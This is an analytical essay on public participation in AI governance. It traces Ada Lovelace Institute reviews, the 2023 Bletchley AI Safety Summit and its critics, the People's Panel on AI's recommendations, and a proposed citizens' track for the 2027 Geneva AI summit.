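The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, approaches the question through public trust in AI. Its paper *What the UK Thinks About AI* (2025) reports a survey of 3,727 UK adults, in which 39% saw AI as a risk to the economy and 20% as an opportunity. Among people who used AI every week, 26% saw it as a risk to society, compared with 56% of people who did not use it. The paper recommends training, visits to places that use AI, broadcast lectures and a national centre where people could try the technology. It also recommends that the government test AI in public services and show that it helps.

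This programme could reach millions of people, which no assembly can do. But the survey does not show that using AI makes people trust it. The survey paper describes a spiral in which people who trust AI also use it more. It also distinguishes tools that people choose, such as chatbots, from systems that make decisions about them. A good experience with a chatbot is little evidence that an algorithm will assess a benefit claim fairly, and Field Reid is mainly concerned with systems that make decisions about people.

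The Tony Blair Institute and Field Reid disagree less than it seems, because the Institute rejects mere marketing and says that public participation in choosing and designing uses of AI helps to build trust. But the launch statement, in the Oxford Internet Institute's *New report calls for decisive government action to help build public trust*, gives governments a legitimate role in building "healthy public attitudes" to AI. Field Reid and colleagues warn that efforts to build trust can put the burden on the public to trust institutions more, when the institutions should become more trustworthy. Distrusting a welfare algorithm because it makes mistakes, for example, is already a healthy attitude.

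### Complications from the 2024 review

Some of the best reasons for caution come from Field Reid's own later work. Her neutral December 2024 review with Modhvadia is about data stewardship, the responsible management of data. It does not evaluate citizens' juries or AI law, but it includes the same steps from informing to empowering people and the same hopes for legitimacy.

Field Reid and Modhvadia found that more participation does not necessarily give participants more power. Some organisations depend on donated data but give donors little control over its use. Others let donors revise their consent as projects change and give them a formal role in governance.

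More participation also does not always mean more inclusion. A scheme may attract many volunteers but still miss people who lack the time, confidence or internet access to join. The legitimacy argument began with the people officials hear from least. If participation mainly adds the views of people officials already hear from, it makes the decision look more legitimate without fixing that problem.

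The two authors also say that there is not yet enough evaluation to tell whether the hopes for participatory data stewardship are realistic, or whether it would deliver value if organisations adopted it widely. They left that question to a later project. This leaves a considerable gap in the argument that participation makes policy better. It matters less to the argument that people are owed a say, because that argument doesn't depend on results.

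### Do people want a say?

A 2025 Ada Lovelace Institute survey found that 60% of UK adults did not feel they had meaningful input into government decisions about AI, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI*. The Institute's polling that year also found that 84% feared the government would put partnerships with large technology companies ahead of the public interest, according to TechRound's *Public Don't Trust Tech Companies, Reports Find*.

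These figures support the step about low trust, but feeling unheard is different from wanting to spend several weekends in an assembly. Some of the 60% may only want ministers to do what the polls already favour. The petition to Parliament *Hold an urgent Citizens’ Assembly on AI and enact its recommendations* attracted 85 signatures before it closed in September 2025, according to Parallel Parliament. Petitions depend heavily on publicity, so this is weak evidence of indifference. The 32 Council members who volunteered to return after two years are a better sign that people value the experience once they have had it.

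The Edinburgh proposal came from a one-day event on 26 March 2026, which the University of Edinburgh's *Data and AI Exchange* describes as a meeting of 99 representatives of Scottish and UK public life. They came from government, the NHS, finance, universities and civic groups, with some members of the wider public. Oliver Escobar, the professor of public policy and democratic innovation who designed the event, calls it a stakeholder assembly. Its members were not a random sample of the public. The university presents the 16 recommendations as its own, shaped by the discussions.

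The event shows that people who work with AI policy see a need for a citizens' assembly, but it is little evidence of public demand. The proposal is more ambitious than most of what Field Reid could draw on in 2023. The University of Edinburgh wants a permanent, properly funded assembly that would include the people AI decisions affect most, among them children. A permanent body could return to a question when the technology changed and ask ministers what had become of its last recommendations. The Citizens' Biometrics Council got one such chance, and only because a regulator decided to invite it back.

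## The 2023 AI Safety Summit and the absence of the public

In November 2023 the UK government hosted the first AI Safety Summit, a two-day, invitation-only meeting at Bletchley Park. It focused on *frontier AI*, the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day. According to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), the aim was to identify the next steps for developing these models safely. On 1 November ministers, researchers and company representatives met in eight closed roundtables. Their topics included whether the models might help people make biological weapons and whether humans could lose control of them.

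### The objection in the 2023 review

Field Reid, Colom and Modhvadia timed their review of public attitudes for policymakers preparing for the Summit. They noted that the government had invited "international governments, leading AI companies and experts in research", and argued that the discussions also had to involve the people AI affects.

They also thought the summit's topic was too narrow. They wrote that AI safety has no agreed definition, but that in medicine, air travel and food, the idea of safety helps ensure that the public can trust what it uses. They wanted a similarly broad idea of safety for AI, because officials who focus on national security, for example, may miss what worries people most. The studies they reviewed had found worries about job losses, everyday surveillance and welfare algorithms.

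The agenda was a little broader than this criticism suggests. One roundtable covered crime, elections and global inequality, according to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), a set of summaries agreed with the chairs. But the roundtable covered only harms that frontier models might cause, and far simpler systems can wrongly refuse someone a benefit.

The evidence for the objection is also incomplete. The three authors acknowledge that the studies they reviewed did not necessarily ask about safety. The studies show that people worry about welfare algorithms, but not that people would rather have ministers discuss those algorithms than biological weapons.

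Field Reid's press statement was milder than the review. Quoted as Octavia Reeve in Research Live's *Ada Lovelace Institute publishes AI evidence review*, she said that "Governing AI requires the meaningful involvement of people and communities", particularly those most affected, and that she hoped the review would guide policymakers. She did not criticise the Summit. Colom made a sharper point in the same article, restating the Institute's founding principle that decisions about AI are not legitimate if they leave out the people most affected.

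### The open letter and the joint statement

Other critics were much harsher. On 30 October more than 100 organisations, experts and campaigners sent an open letter to Prime Minister Rishi Sunak. The TUC, the federation of British trade unions, coordinated it with Connected by Data and the Open Rights Group, which campaigns on digital rights. According to the TUC, the signatories called the Summit "a closed door event" and "a missed opportunity", and said it had marginalised the workers and communities that AI affects most. They complained that the government was preoccupied with remote risks while algorithms were already getting people fired and lenders were profiling applicants by postcode. They wanted the communities most exposed to harm to have an "equal seat at the table", a bigger demand than any in Field Reid's statement. Neither she nor the Ada Lovelace Institute is among the signatories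 the TUC named.

The Institute did sign a joint statement by 12 civil society organisations and individuals who attended the Summit, which appears in the AI Now Institute's *As leaders look to international dialogues*. Field Reid did not sign it personally. Most of it concerns regulation. The signatories wanted governments to enforce existing laws, make independent testing compulsory and stop companies from assessing their own work. They also admitted that they were "a limited few" and could not speak for all the communities that AI affects.

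### The case for a small meeting

Matt Clifford, Sunak's representative on AI, helped lead the preparations. He expected about 100 attendees, which meant "making very tough choices about invitations", according to DIGIT, a technology news site. He told UKTN (2023) that the purpose was to scrutinise the companies building potentially dangerous systems, and denied that the organisers were shutting others out.

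Sunak gave the reason for the narrow topic in a speech reported in Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded 'missed opportunity'*. He said nobody needed to lose sleep over existential risk yet, but the consequences would be so serious that he wanted governments to agree on a first international statement about it. A narrow topic makes such a statement easier to agree on. China and the United States both want to keep AI from helping terrorists build a weapon, whereas a discussion of police surveillance would probably have divided them at once.

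The European Union and 28 countries, including China, India, Brazil, Indonesia and Nigeria, signed the Bletchley Declaration at the Summit after only ten weeks of preparation. South Korea and France agreed to host further summits, and the UK's new AI Safety Institute, which Sunak had announced a week earlier, gained a partner institute in the United States.

In *After the Summit*, Hawes and Hall (2023) defend the meeting better than anyone else who also saw its faults. They call the Declaration's commitments "broad and high level", but point out that no other forum seemed about to bring countries together on long-term risks. They also doubt that the Summit held back work on present harms. They find the complaint about who was missing harder to dismiss, because many organisations that defend human rights had no place there.

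The official list of participants in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) answers part of that complaint. It includes 46 academic and civil society bodies and 40 companies and other industry participants. The Ada Lovelace Institute, the Algorithmic Justice League, the AI Now Institute and the Mozilla Foundation are all on it. AI Now and Mozilla had also signed the open letter, so they were criticising a meeting they could attend. But the list includes no trade union or group of citizens. The review's objection therefore still holds for ordinary people, though not for the organisations that study and campaign for the public.

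The UK government held no citizens' jury before the summit, though ministers could have read a jury's conclusions before they arrived. Limited space is a fair reason to keep most people out of a diplomatic meeting, but it does not explain why there was no jury. Officials did collect views in advance, but in its summary of that exercise, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), the government thanks business leaders, academics and civil society for them.

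### The People's Panel on AI

Connected by Data convened a panel similar to that jury, without the government. The People's Panel on AI met during the AI Fringe, a week of public events that companies, universities and charities organised in London and elsewhere to widen the discussion beyond frontier AI. Connected by Data's *People's Panel on AI* (2023) describes a plan for the Sortition Foundation to select 12 people by lottery. Eleven took part, from across England. Field Reid sat on the advisory group, and the Ada Lovelace Institute paid for an independent evaluation.

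The panel spent four days in London. Members listened to Fringe sessions at the British Library, questioned experts, tried out generative AI tools and discussed what they had learned with professional facilitators from the firm Hopkins Van Mil. They followed the Summit from outside. On 2 November they watched recordings of its closing plenary from the day before, according to Connected by Data's *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 4* (2023). The next day they presented seven recommendations, which Davies published in full. In brief, they wanted:

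1. a global governing body for AI, made up of citizens, impartial experts and governments, with the global south included in its work;
2. a British system of AI governance with citizens "at the heart of decision making", informed by roundtables of scientists, companies, academics and civil society;
3. education about AI at school, at home and at work, covering risks such as addiction to social media as well as opportunities;
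4. training for people whose jobs AI changes, perhaps from a fund that employers pay into;
5. a continuing national conversation, with the panel kept on as part of it;
6. collaboration on a vision of life in which AI meets human needs;
7. transparency from everyone involved, for example through a "black box flight recorder" that protects a company's secrets until something goes wrong.

The training fund and the flight recorder are specific enough for a government department to estimate their cost. Most of the others are aims that officials would still have to turn into policy. Three of the seven (the first, second and fifth) would give citizens a larger role. Connected by Data also campaigns for this, and had helped to coordinate the open letter that same week. The facilitators came from another firm, and jurors who enjoy the work may well decide by themselves that there should be more of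 it, but a panel with a different host might have given citizens' involvement less weight.

The panel's 11 members wanted the week's agenda to include more about present harms, especially through social media, and about the power of technologists, as Field Reid and the campaigners might have predicted. More surprisingly, they also welcomed the Declaration's recognition of AI safety and asked for practical systems to deal with AI as a possible weapon of mass destruction. The campaigners were impatient with remote risks, but the panel wanted governments to deal with these as well as present harms.

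### Feasible, but with no duty to listen

The panel is good evidence that public deliberation can be organised as quickly as a summit. Connected by Data and its partners designed and ran it in six weeks, while the government took ten to organise the Summit itself. Henrietta Hopkins, who ran the deliberation, had feared that working so fast would not do it justice. According to Connected by Data's account of the March 2024 event, she said there that she had kept to the principles of deliberation and now wanted to use "lightning deliberation" elsewhere. Connected by Data, which like Hopkins had an interest in calling the panel a success, also says that it cost a small share of the total for such a summit, but gives no figure in that account.

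Panel members could also contribute without prior knowledge of AI. Some knew almost nothing about it on the Monday and were making recommendations by the Friday. In *Perspectives from the AI Fringe*, a collection of views from the week, the panel's organisers write that "no one group can speak for the entire public", but that this one added points the debate would otherwise have lacked. One of their facilitators reported that several members left with fewer fears and more confidence to challenge bad uses of AI.

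The panel could not show whether a government would act on such advice. Its members presented their recommendations the day after the Summit closed and two days after governments agreed the Declaration, too late to change it. Nobody with power over the outcome had promised to reply. Representatives of techUK (the technology industry's trade body), Google, Mozilla and the Ada Lovelace Institute responded at the presentation, where Antony Walker of techUK told the panel that "we haven't heard enough from the people".

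Panel members later spoke at events about AI in schools, according to Connected by Data (2024). But speakers at the March 2024 event still considered it a challenge to get policymakers to take the recommendations seriously.

Some people at Bletchley had seemed ready to listen to the public. The roundtable on AI in society concluded that governments should seek out a wide cross-section of citizens, for example to sit on advisory boards. Alexandra van Huffelen, the Dutch digital minister, wanted trade unions and "ordinary people" at future summits, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Safety Summit*. Angela McLean, the UK government's chief scientific adviser, reported back from the roundtable on science and left inclusivity until last because she thought it the most important point. She said decision-makers had to find ways to "not just consult with the public, but actually hear what they have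 to say".

In March 2024, after McLean's speech at AI UK, the Alan Turing Institute's conference, the audience voted to ask her about the role of public voice in decisions about AI. Helena Hollis reports in *AI UK Conference* that McLean talked only about using AI to analyse free-text survey responses. When the moderator then asked about methods such as citizens' juries, McLean kept to the same subject. Hollis worked with Connected by Data, had asked the question and was disappointed by the answer, so her account is not neutral. An answer given on stage is also not government policy. But if Hollis is right, McLean had returned to the kind of consultation that she had called inadequate at Bletchley, with AI added to analyse the replies.

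### From Seoul to Geneva

The hosts of the next summits gave the public little more of a role. The Seoul summit in May 2024 brought together governments and "select" leaders from industry, academia and civil society, according to the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit programme* (2024). Before the Paris summit of February 2025, the French organisers opened an online consultation in which people could suggest ideas and vote on them, though it did not involve deliberation. At the summit in India in February 2026, researchers and practitioners who work on public participation held their own symposium alongside the main event, much as the People's Panel had met alongside the Bletchley summit.

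Organised civil society has also had trouble influencing these meetings, although its representatives attended. The Global Network Initiative, which brings together technology companies, academics and human rights groups, calls in *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* for civil society and academics to move "beyond representation" and help set the agenda. If professional campaigners who attend cannot do that, a few citizens attending would probably struggle as well.

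The symposium in India led to a more ambitious plan, a *citizens' track* for global AI governance, which Field Reid proposed in a July 2026 white paper with Tim Davies, Susan Oman and Rich Wilson. According to Davies's summary, *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, communities around the world would hold their own assemblies on AI, and international meetings would create "docking points" where leaders would consider the assemblies' conclusions. The proposal is aimed at two meetings, the UN's new Global Dialogue on AI Governance and the next AI summit, in Geneva in 2027.

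A docking point is a better design than adding citizens to the guest list. Bletchley's organisers could cite a lack of space as a reason not to invite more people, but a docking point needs only a place on the agenda. It also does not rely on one small group to represent the world.

The white paper was published for the opening of the first UN Dialogue in Geneva. Field Reid and Oman were to launch a companion case book there, according to the University of Sheffield's *Putting People In The Lead of AI Governance at the UN* (2026). The case book covers more than 80 participatory and deliberative projects on AI from the previous five years, with over 200,000 participants from more than 95 countries. That averages about 2,500 people a project, far more than any jury, so some must have been very large exercises of another kind. Davies thanks Field Reid for her help with the research in his weekly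 notes for Connected by Data (2026).

From 6 to 10 July a coalition of research and campaign groups also ran a booth on public voice at AI for Good, a UN technology summit in Geneva. Visitors could browse the case book on an interactive map and see the University of Sheffield's public awareness campaign. The team wanted to promote public involvement amid the "AI hype that otherwise pervaded the Expo", according to Connected by Data's *Towards a Citizens Track on AI Governance*. A booth can win supporters, but it gives the public no more say in a decision than the Fringe did.

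Davies's summary is confident about what the track could achieve. He writes that the evidence is "clear" that participation can bring people into technical, high-stakes global discussions, and that it builds legitimacy and cuts through political gridlock. The People's Panel and the case book support the first claim. The claims about legitimacy and gridlock go further than Field Reid's own December 2024 review, which found too little evaluation to judge similar hopes for participation on data. Evaluators of the Global Assembly on climate had also seen how hard it was to influence institutions.

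Switzerland will host the summit on 21 and 22 June 2027. Its foreign ministry has helped fund the early work on the citizens' track, which suggests some official interest. Albert Rösti, a Swiss minister, told the UN Dialogue that AI governance should be "genuinely multi-stakeholder", according to Swissinfo's *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance* (2026). That phrase need not include citizens, since companies, charities and universities are stakeholders too. Rösti also said Switzerland would use the summit to press for everyone, including developing countries, to take part in AI. However, La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026), an agency report of the speech, does not mention a citizens' track.

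In August the Swiss government put Fabiola Gianotti, the former head of the physics laboratory CERN, in charge of carrying out its plans for the summit and set aside nearly 6 million francs to organise it, according to ICTjournal's *Le Conseil fédéral fixe le cap du Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). The white paper asks outside funders to support the community assemblies, but only the hosts can give the assemblies a place on the agenda. Even then, the docking points in Davies's summary would oblige leaders only to "hear, consider and engage with" what citizens conclude. The parliament of Ostbelgien must give reasons when it rejects a recommendation, and a similar rule in Geneva would let people see whether the assemblies had made any difference.
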